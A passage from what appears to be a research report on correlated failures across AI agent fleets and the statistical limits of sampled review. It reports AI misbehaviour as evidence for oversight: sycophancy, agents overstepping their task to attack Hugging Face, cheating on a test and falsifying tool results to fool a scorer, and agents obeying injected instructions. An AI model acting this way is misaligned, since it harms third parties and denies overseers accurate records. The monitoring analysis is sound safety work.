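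A shock can also be widespread but short. If 30% of actions fail for one hour, and the fleet works evenly around the clock, the failures make up less than 0.2% of the week's actions. A reviewer who draws 20 actions from the whole week would catch the shock only about 3.5% of the time. To have a 99.9% chance of catching such a shock in any given hour, the reviewer would need to read 20 actions from every hour, or 3,360 a week.

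The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer recognises only one failing action in ten, a sample of 20 actions will expose the shock 46% of the time. Reading 100 actions raises this to 95%, but only if the reviewer's misses are independent of one another. If there is instead an even chance that the reviewer cannot recognise this kind of failure at all, no sample size can raise the chance of detection above 50%. JPMorgan's supervisors, who used the same unapproved apps as their staff, had a problem of this sort. A reviewer who checks agents' prices against the same outdated price list the agents used would have it too.

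Detection may come too late even when it is certain. In the all-or-nothing fleet, one record from the bad day is enough to reveal the problem, but by then 10,000 agents have failed. The firm could delete any unsent emails the agents had drafted, but if they had sent irreversible payments, finding the cause would help only with the next day's payments.

### Tail losses in a large fleet

Banks have long had to plan for rare losses that arrive together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies methods from that kind of planning to agent fleets. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. Its numbers illustrate the argument and are not estimates from real fleets.

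Their Theorem 2.4 concerns whether a firm can dilute its risk by adding more agents. They write the harm from agent *k* in a given period as

*L*ₖ = *a*ₖ*MB* + ξₖ.

*B* is 1 if a common shock occurs and 0 otherwise, and the probability of a shock is *p*ₛ. *M* is the size of the harm the shock causes, and *a*ₖ is how exposed the agent is to it. ξₖ is harm that comes from the agent alone. It is independent of the shock and of the other agents, and its mean is μ.

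As the fleet grows, the average of the agents' separate harms approaches μ, by the law of large numbers. The shock doesn't average out, because *B* has the same value for every agent. If the average exposure is 1, the average total harm per agent approaches μ in a period without a shock and *M* + μ in a period with one.

The expected loss over all periods is *Mp*ₛ + μ, which can look modest if shocks are rare. Nagaraj and Lee therefore also calculate the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst periods. At a level τ of 95%, it is the average over the worst 5%. The formal definition is

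ES_τ = (1 / (1 − τ)) ∫ VaR_u d*u*, with *u* running from τ to 1,

where VaR_u, the value at risk, is the loss at the *u*th quantile, so that VaR₀.₉₅ is the loss that marks the start of the worst 5%. Provided that the probability of a shock is no greater than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall of a very large fleet approaches

*Mp*ₛ / (1 − τ) + μ.

This exceeds the expected loss by *Mp*ₛτ / (1 − τ), and adding agents doesn't reduce the gap. The gap is zero only if the shock can't happen or does no harm.

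Nagaraj and Lee give an example where *M* is 1, μ is 0.15, τ is 95% and a shock has a probability of 3%. Out of 100 typical periods, three have a shock and a loss of 1.15 per agent, and the other 97 have a loss of 0.15, so the expected loss is 0.18. The worst five periods are the three with a shock and two ordinary ones, so the expected shortfall is (3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15) / 5, or 0.75, about four times the expected loss. When they simulated fleets of up to 2,048 agents, the expected shortfall settled at 0.752. Without the shock, the expected loss would be 0.15 at any fleet size, and the expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

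The two fleets of 10,000 agents have equal average failure rates but differ on the same measure. On the worst 5% of days, an average of about 121 agents fail in the scattered fleet and 2,000 in the all-or-nothing fleet. If both fleets grew to a million agents, the average share failing on those days would drop from 1.21% to 1.02% in the scattered fleet and stay at 20% in the all-or-nothing fleet.

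Nagaraj and Lee present their theorem as a counterpart to Vasicek and Gordy's single-factor models of credit risk. In those models, every borrower's chance of default depends on one shared factor, such as the state of the economy. Once that state is known, defaults are independent, and a bank with thousands of small loans can predict its losses closely. But making more loans doesn't protect the bank from a recession, because the new borrowers are in the same economy. In a fleet, the shared model takes the place of the economy, and the factor has only two states, shock or no shock.

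Credit researchers later found that defaults cluster more than observable economic conditions can explain, and added a hidden factor called frailty. Nagaraj and Lee compare frailty to the state of a shared model, which the firm running the fleet can only partly observe. If the comparison holds, a firm that tracked every known cause of shared failures would still underestimate how often its agents fail together.

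The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that one event can harm every agent, and its proof can't show how often such events happen or how much harm they do. But the theorem does refute the idea that a firm can rely on the size of its fleet to smooth out its losses, as an insurer relies on having many unrelated customers.

It also assumes that agents ignore one another. Nagaraj and Lee relax this by letting each agent's harm rise by a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers, which multiplies the expected shortfall by 1 / (1 − λ). If λ is 0.6, the 0.75 becomes about 1.88. Without a common shock, this interaction raises the average harm in a large fleet but doesn't make some periods much worse than others. The exception is a fleet whose agents defer to one another more when conditions are bad. Nagaraj and Lee prove that such a fleet would have correlated losses even if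 every agent ran on a different model, but they call the behaviour a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it yet.

They consider the lack of data a more serious limitation. The probability of a shock is the most important number in the model, and it is also the hardest to estimate, because a firm may have seen "zero or one" fleet-wide events in its history. They recommend assuming pessimistic values and checking how much the answer changes. In their example, the expected shortfall is 0.35 if the probability of a shock is 1% and 1.15 if it is 5%. If each period is a week, a firm with a year of clean samples can't rule out either value.

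## Why agents on one model fail together, and how often

A firm that can't estimate the chance of a fleet-wide failure from its own records can still look at what its agents have in common. They run on the same weights, receive the same updates and work in the same environment. They usually have the same instructions and tools, and some can pass messages to one another. Any of these can make their failures correlated, although each also leaves room for agents to differ.

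### Shared weights

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the software draws one at random from those probabilities. Copies of a model given the same text have the same probabilities but can get different draws, so two copies with the same ambiguous request may choose different tools, and one may make a mistake that the other avoids.

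How much this randomness helps depends on how the model's failures are spread over tasks. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a copy fails on task *x*. Once the task is fixed, the copies' draws are independent, so two copies both fail with probability *p*(*x*)². If both copies always receive the same task, and the tasks vary, the correlation between their failures is

ρ = Var(*p*(*x*)) / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)),

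where *p̄* is the average of *p*(*x*). This is the formula used earlier for brokerages, with tasks in place of firms.

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on average. If it has a 1% chance of failing on every task, ρ is 0. If it always fails on one task in a hundred and never on the others, ρ is 1. If it fails half the time on two tasks in a hundred and never on the others, ρ is about 0.5. In that last case, randomness in the model's output makes some copies succeed where others fail, but all the failures still fall on the same 2% of tasks.

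A model's outputs seem to vary less than random sampling might suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which the code a model wrote varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the prompts or the sampling randomness did not fix this, and models fine-tuned on human feedback varied even less.

Giving the copies different tasks does much more to keep them from failing together. If each agent takes its tasks independently from the same varied queue, the agents' failures are independent, however many weak spots the model has. The weak spots only determine the failure rate, which a random sample can measure. Shared weights can produce a day with unusually many failures only if something brings many agents to the same weak spot at once or gives all of them a new one.

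### A shared update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave every ChatGPT user a new version of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users around then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

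The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares how two versions do with real users, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the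 good results, despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI's A/B test sampled real use, and a larger sample would probably not have helped. The test would have included flattering answers, but it judged them by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often like flattery. Testing ten times as many users would have measured the same approval more precisely. Training had also rewarded the model for thumbs-ups, so the test relied on a signal that had contributed to the flattery.

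By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, real use had shown OpenAI that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. This supports the argument that fleet-wide faults are easy to notice and can be repaired all at once, though the repair came too late for anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

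Even a faulty update doesn't make every copy fail all the time. For example, a model that flatters users too much has little opportunity to do so when someone asks it to convert ounces to grams. OpenAI did not publish the share of conversations affected, so nobody outside the company can calculate how strongly the failures were correlated. An organisation can keep a new fault from reaching all its agents at once by updating them in stages.

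The rate at which updates go wrong is hard to estimate. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch. If the withdrawn version was one of them, and no other was as bad, a 90% confidence interval for the chance that an update fails this way is 1% to 66%.

### Shared instructions and tools

OpenAI's edit to ChatGPT's instructions that Sunday night altered the model's behaviour for everyone without changing its weights. A mistaken edit would spread just as fast. Organisations probably edit instructions more often than they train models, and test those edits less, because rewriting a paragraph is much easier than training a model.

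Tools can cause shared failures even if the model has no flaws. If a database returns last month's prices, every agent that consults it will quote the wrong price, including agents running on another company's model.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example from a simulated stock market. The trading agents all started with the same cash and holdings, so they reached their limits at similar moments and reacted in similar ways, whichever model they ran on.

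Their paper separates what agents share through the model from what they share through their circumstances. It divides the unexplained part of each agent's behaviour into three components: one common to agents on the same family of models, with variance σ_a², one common to all agents in the same circumstances, with variance σ_p², and one that belongs to the agent alone, with variance σ_ξ². If these components are uncorrelated, the correlation between two agents on the same family is

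(σ_a² + σ_p²) / (σ_a² + σ_p² + σ_ξ²),

and between two agents on different families it is

σ_p² / (σ_a² + σ_p² + σ_ξ²).

If the model accounted for 30% of the variance, the circumstances for 20% and the individual agent for 50%, the correlation would be 0.5 between agents in the same family and 0.2 between agents in different families. A firm that moved half its fleet to another vendor would reduce the correlation between the two halves from 0.5 to 0.2. The remaining correlation would come from the instructions, tools and starting conditions the halves still shared.

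A faulty shared instruction or tool affects only the tasks that involve it. An error in the refund policy, for example, doesn't affect an agent that schedules meetings. A fleet of agents with varied jobs is therefore safer than one in which every agent processes refunds, unless the error is in the general instructions at the top of every agent's record.

### A shared trigger

Agents can fail together even when an organisation hasn't changed its model, instructions or tools, because many of them may meet the same circumstance in their environment. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) looks for this in 38,452 public trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what agents did. The trajectories come from two benchmarks, τ-bench, which tests agents on tasks such as customer service, and AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in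 the material they read.

The analysis covers external effects, which are tool calls that change something outside the agent. A fixed list of words identifies them: pay, refund, delete, update, send and create. External effects made up 22% of all tool calls. A single agent usually produced only a few, near the end of its task, so no agent caused a burst of them by itself.

For τ-bench, Mohammadi took the 165 tasks that agents had attempted at least three times and treated the attempts at each task as a small fleet, to test whether the task or the agent determined which effect occurred. If the task did, attempts at the same task should agree more often than attempts at different tasks.

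Some agreement would occur by chance, especially for common effects, and a permutation test measures how much. Suppose three agents attempt a task about a damaged parcel and all issue refunds, while three others attempt a task about a change of address and all make updates. The researcher shuffles the six effects among the six attempts, which keeps three refunds and three updates but removes their connection to the tasks. The researcher then measures the agreement within each task again, and repeats the process many times to estimate how much agreement to expect if effects were equally common but unconnected to tasks. The *z* score is the number of standard deviations of the shuffled results that separate the real agreement from the shuffled average.

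In the real data, *z* reached 198. Values above about 3 are very unlikely to arise by chance, so the task clearly affects what agents do. But *z* grows with the amount of data as well as with the strength of the pattern, and this pattern is to be expected, since a task that calls for a refund should lead every competent agent to issue one. The τ-bench result shows that agents in the same situation act alike, whether or not they are right.

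The AgentDojo result is closer to a failure. Agents working on different tasks for different users came across the same malicious instruction in a shared resource. Mohammadi examined the 35 planted instructions that agents encountered in at least 20 runs. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered a given instruction produced the same external effect, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. The paper doesn't give the corresponding rate for agents that never saw the instruction, so some of the 84% may have been sending messages or making updates that users had asked for. Even so, having different tasks did not stop the agents from acting alike after they read the same text.

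The common-shock formula converts these percentages into values of ρ. Suppose 0.5% of agents fail on an ordinary day and a malicious instruction appears on 1% of days. The table shows the correlation between two agents on the same day, assuming agents encounter the instruction at random.

| Share of the fleet that meets the instruction | 48% of them follow it | 84% of them follow it |
|---|---|---|
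| 100% | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.012 |

The share of the fleet that encounters the trigger matters as much as how the agents respond to it. If one agent in ten opens the poisoned document, the fleet is about as correlated as the brokers at a large firm, for whom ρ was somewhere between 0.002 and 0.025. If every agent opens it, the correlation is comparable to that in the hypothetical example of staff using unapproved apps. Differences in the agents' tasks therefore still reduce the correlation, but mainly by sending agents to different documents.

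A trigger doesn't have to be an attack on individual agents. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which agents that all ran on one model traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the agents could see a signal of it. As agents replaced noise traders, the market price followed the true value more closely.

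The researchers then added eight pieces of commentary to every agent's text in every round, each containing a false claim that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30% and an instruction to trade on the lower figure. In a market made up entirely of agents, the price now strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of noise traders. With neutral commentary, every order had moved the price in the right direction. With the false commentary, that share fell to 68%, 54% and 42% for the three models. The agents were partly following instructions, and the researchers repeated each condition only three times. But the experiment, unusually, tested many copies of one model together, and it shows that the similarity that had made the market more accurate reduced its accuracy when every agent received the same false commentary.

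### Messages between agents

The channels described so far don't require contact between agents, but contact can make matters worse because one agent's failure can then cause another's. The best-documented case was in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, on several models, through a difficult cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but many found an unsanctioned way to leave messages for one another through an internal service they shared.

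Three investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the activity concerned ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of the agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. The investigators had far too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, so their counts are approximate.

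Other channels also contributed. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes only about 5% of the activity to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and most of the rest to one unreleased internal model, so most of the participants had the same weights. Agents that could neither solve their tasks nor give up also had a common reason to look for another way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Some of the 198 were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

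Messages then brought in agents with other tasks. On 11 July, one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face, and another reproduced it and posted the result. Hundreds of agents left their tasks to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, if only briefly. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but joined because it might help the others. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused over whether it was authorised to continue, and another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

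Some agents also gained a great deal of influence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a single agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents whose records the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to that one agent.

If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. At that rate, a reviewer who opened 20 of the agents' records at random would have had about an even chance of finding an attacker, and little reason to guess that it was one of hundreds. Attackers made up 58% of the agents that used the board and over 90% of those already established there. A fleet-wide average would have hidden how strongly the agents in contact with one another were correlated.

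Contact may not have caused all of that difference. The agents that found the board had often gone looking for ways around their tasks, so they might have been more inclined to misbehave anyway. No event like the brokerage mergers separates the two explanations here, so the timing of the rush on 11 July is the best evidence that messages mattered.

The incident also undermines the usual assumption in sampled review that the records are accurate. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined, about 7%, contained tool results the agents had falsified. The cases they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. Still, a reviewer who reads a falsified transcript has no independent check on what the agent did. OpenAI did not uncover the agents' activity through its own monitoring until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly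 disclosed the intrusion. An internal OpenAI team had seen an agent posting messages in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know the message board existed.

Most of the agents never used the board, so isolation evidently limited the damage. Some of the agents that did use it got in each other's way or ignored requests to pause. The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to an ordinary fleet, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test that asked them to break into software. But many commercial agents are meant to exchange messages, and an organisation can't rely on isolation for those agents.

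### Whether a second model would help

An organisation could reduce its dependence on one set of weights by running its agents on models from several companies. How much this would help depends on how often different models make the same mistakes, which researchers have studied more than how often copies of one model do.

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a set of evaluations run by Stanford University, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The real models agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so chance agreement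 would be 12.7%, but the models agreed 42% of the time.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

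This measure doesn't capture how often two models are wrong at the same time. Two models that each miss 20% of questions would both miss 4% if their errors were independent, and they could still give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The one-third baseline is also right only if all wrong answers are equally tempting. Good exam writers include a wrong option that looks right, and two people might choose it independently.

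Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, deal with both problems. They put 38 models through ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models they took every pairing of attempts in which at least one was wrong, and counted the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then calculated the share that chance would produce, given how often each model is wrong and how strongly each question's wrong answers attract the other 36 models. The corrected score is

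κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If two models give the same wrong answer in 20% of these pairings and chance predicts 10%, κ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

Their main interest was whether a firm could predict which models would fail together from the way they write. They gave the models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together. If *C*(*x*) is the size of text *x* after compression, and *xy* is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

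(*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}.

Two responses that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together have a distance of (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. A smaller distance means the texts share more patterns. Tieman and Markou also scrambled the order of the bytes in each response and measured the distances again, to remove the part due only to how often each character appears. They take what remains as a sign of how differently two models generate text, and call it generative-process diversity.

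Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. The average κ was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. After adjusting for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between diversity and κ was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly negative on only four. The choice of a second model therefore makes some difference. The models answered without tools, so agents might behave differently.

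Forecasts give a much higher number, though it is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the three models were worth about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for effective sample size. The models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, but the correlation barely changed when Spiro removed the questions that all three had answered correctly and with extreme confidence.

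But the calculation subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts, which makes their errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters give random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, independent of the events and of each other. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Spiro compares 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

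Ross and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing actions. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, used a regression to remove the part of each model's trades that responded to a gap between price and value, and correlated what was left. As with effective sample size, correlation limits how much averaging over more models can help. They estimated that the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. The ratio gives a correlation of about 0.5.

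The correlation was higher between more capable models, as Kim and colleagues also found, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues' data are too limited to support their conclusion that adding providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour. Seven models make only 21 pairs, few of which could have come from the same company, and pairs that share a model aren't independent observations. Tieman and Markou allowed for this overlap by resampling whole models, which gives wider intervals that reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

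A second model helps mainly with failures that originate in the first. If an organisation had run half its agents on OpenAI's model and half on another company's in April 2025, OpenAI's update could have affected only the agents on OpenAI's model. A second model would help much less against a wrong price list or a misleading document, because agents on both models would read it.

### Correlation among copies at work

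Most of these studies compare different models on questions with known answers. A firm running a fleet needs to know ρ among copies of one model using tools on the firm's own mix of tasks, and hardly anyone has measured that. Mohammadi's τ-bench comparison comes close because it uses repeated attempts at the same task, but it records which effects occurred, not whether they were mistakes. Tieman and Markou's data include five attempts by each model at every question, but their main results concern pairs of different models.

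In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI systems, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by one model. If the actions had been spread at random across the runs, they would have occurred in about 18 of them, so an agent that overstepped once was more likely to do so again. This pattern resembles repeat offending by brokers, and a supervisor can use it to decide which runs and which model to examine. But the counts don't show whether two copies of that model would have overstepped at the same time.

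A firm could measure part of what it needs fairly easily by giving the same tasks to several copies. If *k* copies attempt a task and *f* of them fail, the share of pairs in which both fail is *f*(*f* − 1)/(*k*(*k* − 1)). The average of this share over many tasks estimates the probability that two copies fail together. Subtracting *p̄*² from that probability and dividing the result by *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) gives ρ for copies on the same task.

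Suppose five copies each attempt the same 1,000 tasks and produce 50 failures in total, a rate of 1%. If the failures fall on 50 different tasks, no two copies fail together, and ρ is about zero. If all five copies fail on the same ten tasks, ρ is 1. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who looked at each attempt separately would see no difference.

This test finds weaknesses in the weights and instructions, on the tasks the firm thought to include. It does not measure how often an update, trigger or message reaches many agents at once, which also affects the correlation between agents doing different tasks on the same day.

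## Rare failures, large volumes and the limits of reviewers

Sampled review would miss serious failures even if the agents in a fleet failed independently. The most damaging failures may occur only once in a hundred thousand actions, while the fleet may take millions of actions a day. Reviewers who read a small fraction of those actions will seldom see one of these failures, and they may not recognise it when they do.

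### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a reviewer reads *n* random actions and finds no failures. If the failure rate is *p*, each action has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, and the whole sample is clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The reviewer wants to know how high *p* could be before a clean sample became surprising, with a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives *np* ≈ 3, or

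*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a reviewer finds no failures in *n* sampled actions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean actions, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1%. A single failure in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

The same equation gives the number of actions a reviewer must read to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

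| Failure rate | Actions to read | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 250,000 |

A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need more than twelve years of reviewing to be fairly sure of seeing one failure that occurs once in 100,000 actions. Measuring how often it happens takes far longer. The relative standard error of a low failure rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures in the sample, so a reviewer needs about 100 failures to estimate the rate to within 20%. Finding that many would mean reviewing ten million actions, which would take more than 800,000 hours.

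### Reading 1% of a large fleet

Fleets large enough for this to be a problem already exist. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents at any one time were doing research and engineering work on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Suppose each agent takes 20 actions an hour around the clock, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each action. Both figures are assumptions, not Anthropic's. The fleet then takes 14.4 million actions a day, and a 1% sample contains 144,000 of them. Reviewing that sample takes 12,000 hours, which is a day's work for 1,500 people on eight-hour shifts, or one reviewer for every 20 agents. If each reviewer works five days a week, the firm needs about 2,100 of them.

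If one action in a million causes serious harm, about 14 such failures happen every day. The sample would contain about one a week on average, but 37% of weekly samples would contain none. Reviewers would spend 84,000 hours reading for each failure in the sample.

Twenty actions an hour may be too low. Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions during August. If each decision was one action by one of the 30,000 agents, each agent averaged about 45 actions an hour. Reviewing a 1% sample would then require about 3,400 people. At the same failure rate, the agents would produce more than 200 serious failures a week, and the sample would contain two or three of them.

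Different assumptions change the size of the workforce and the number of failures, but a 1% random sample still leaves out 99% of the failures on average. Anthropic uses software to check every action instead of relying on people to read at random, and only about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human each week.

### Why unseen harm grows with volume

A firm might reply that a 1% sample is far more than it needs. Precision hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so a daily sample of 3,000 actions, which about 31 people could read, would bound the failure rate at 0.1% in almost any fleet if it contained no failures.

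This is correct if the firm wants to know the failure rate. But the amount of money customers lose depends on the number of failures, and the same bound on the rate permits many more failures in a larger fleet.

| Actions a day | Upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean actions | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 14,400,000 | 0.1% | 14,400 |

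To rule out a given number of failures, reviewers have to read a constant share of the activity. If *D* failures occur in a day and the reviewers read a random share *f* of all actions, the probability that they miss every failure is about (1 − *f*)ᴰ. Ruling out ten or more failures with 95% confidence requires (1 − *f*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *f* must be about 26%. In the example, that is 3.7 million actions a day, which would take about 39,000 people to read, more than the number of agents.

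More reliable agents would reduce the number of failures if their failure rate fell faster than their activity grew. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) makes this point about AI-assisted work in fields such as patent examination, where people's tolerance depends on the absolute number of serious errors. If a fleet's failure rate halved while its activity grew tenfold, it would produce five times as many failures. Reviewers who kept reading 3,000 actions a day would see half as many failures as before and might reasonably report an improvement.

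### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A firm that can't find rare failures by reading might try to predict how often they will occur before it launches the fleet. The rule of three also limits ordinary tests, because each one either produces a failure or doesn't. A tester can learn more from a request by giving it to the model many times and recording the share of harmful answers. Two requests may both get a safe answer on the first attempt even though one produces a harmful answer once in 20 attempts and the other once in a billion.

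In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this share the elicitation probability of a request. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, which a small test is likely to miss. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, therefore estimate how far the highest probability will rise as the number of requests grows.

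They begin by turning each request's elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p* and puts probabilities of very different sizes on a convenient scale. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the theory allows only three shapes for the tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have the shape called Gumbel, for which the share *S*(ψ) of requests that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough:

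log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

The next step is to fit *a* and *b* by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* requests, they extend the line to the point where *S* is 1/*n*, which gives

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and convert the score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% have a probability of at least 10⁻³. A tenfold increase in rarity has shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the trend is a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a quarter at each further tenfold step, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The worst of 10,000 requests should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. The real method extrapolates in the same way, but from ten points instead of two.

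Jones and colleagues tested the accuracy of the forecasts by generating 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

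The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so these large misses concerned very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

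Another of their experiments is closer to an agent fleet. They gave one model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, for jobs in sales, medicine and other fields, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast probability of the worst answer was off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when none of the tested instructions had made the model favour the bad answer, which is when a firm would most need the forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it has tools.

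Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 tests to one day of the 30,000-agent fleet's work would take more than four. They also assumed that requests after launch come from the same distribution as the test requests, so a forecast of this kind leaves out common shocks.

The method needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and estimating small ones by repeated sampling is slow. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single attempt can miss. In its most likely answers, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

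Importance sampling reduces the number of attempts needed. Researchers first alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often. They then draw answers from the altered model and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer once in ten attempts and the original gives it once in 100,000. Each appearance then counts as 0.0001 of a failure. In 500 attempts the answer appears about 50 times, for a total of 0.005, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's probability of 1 in 100,000. Estimating this by sampling from the original model would take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

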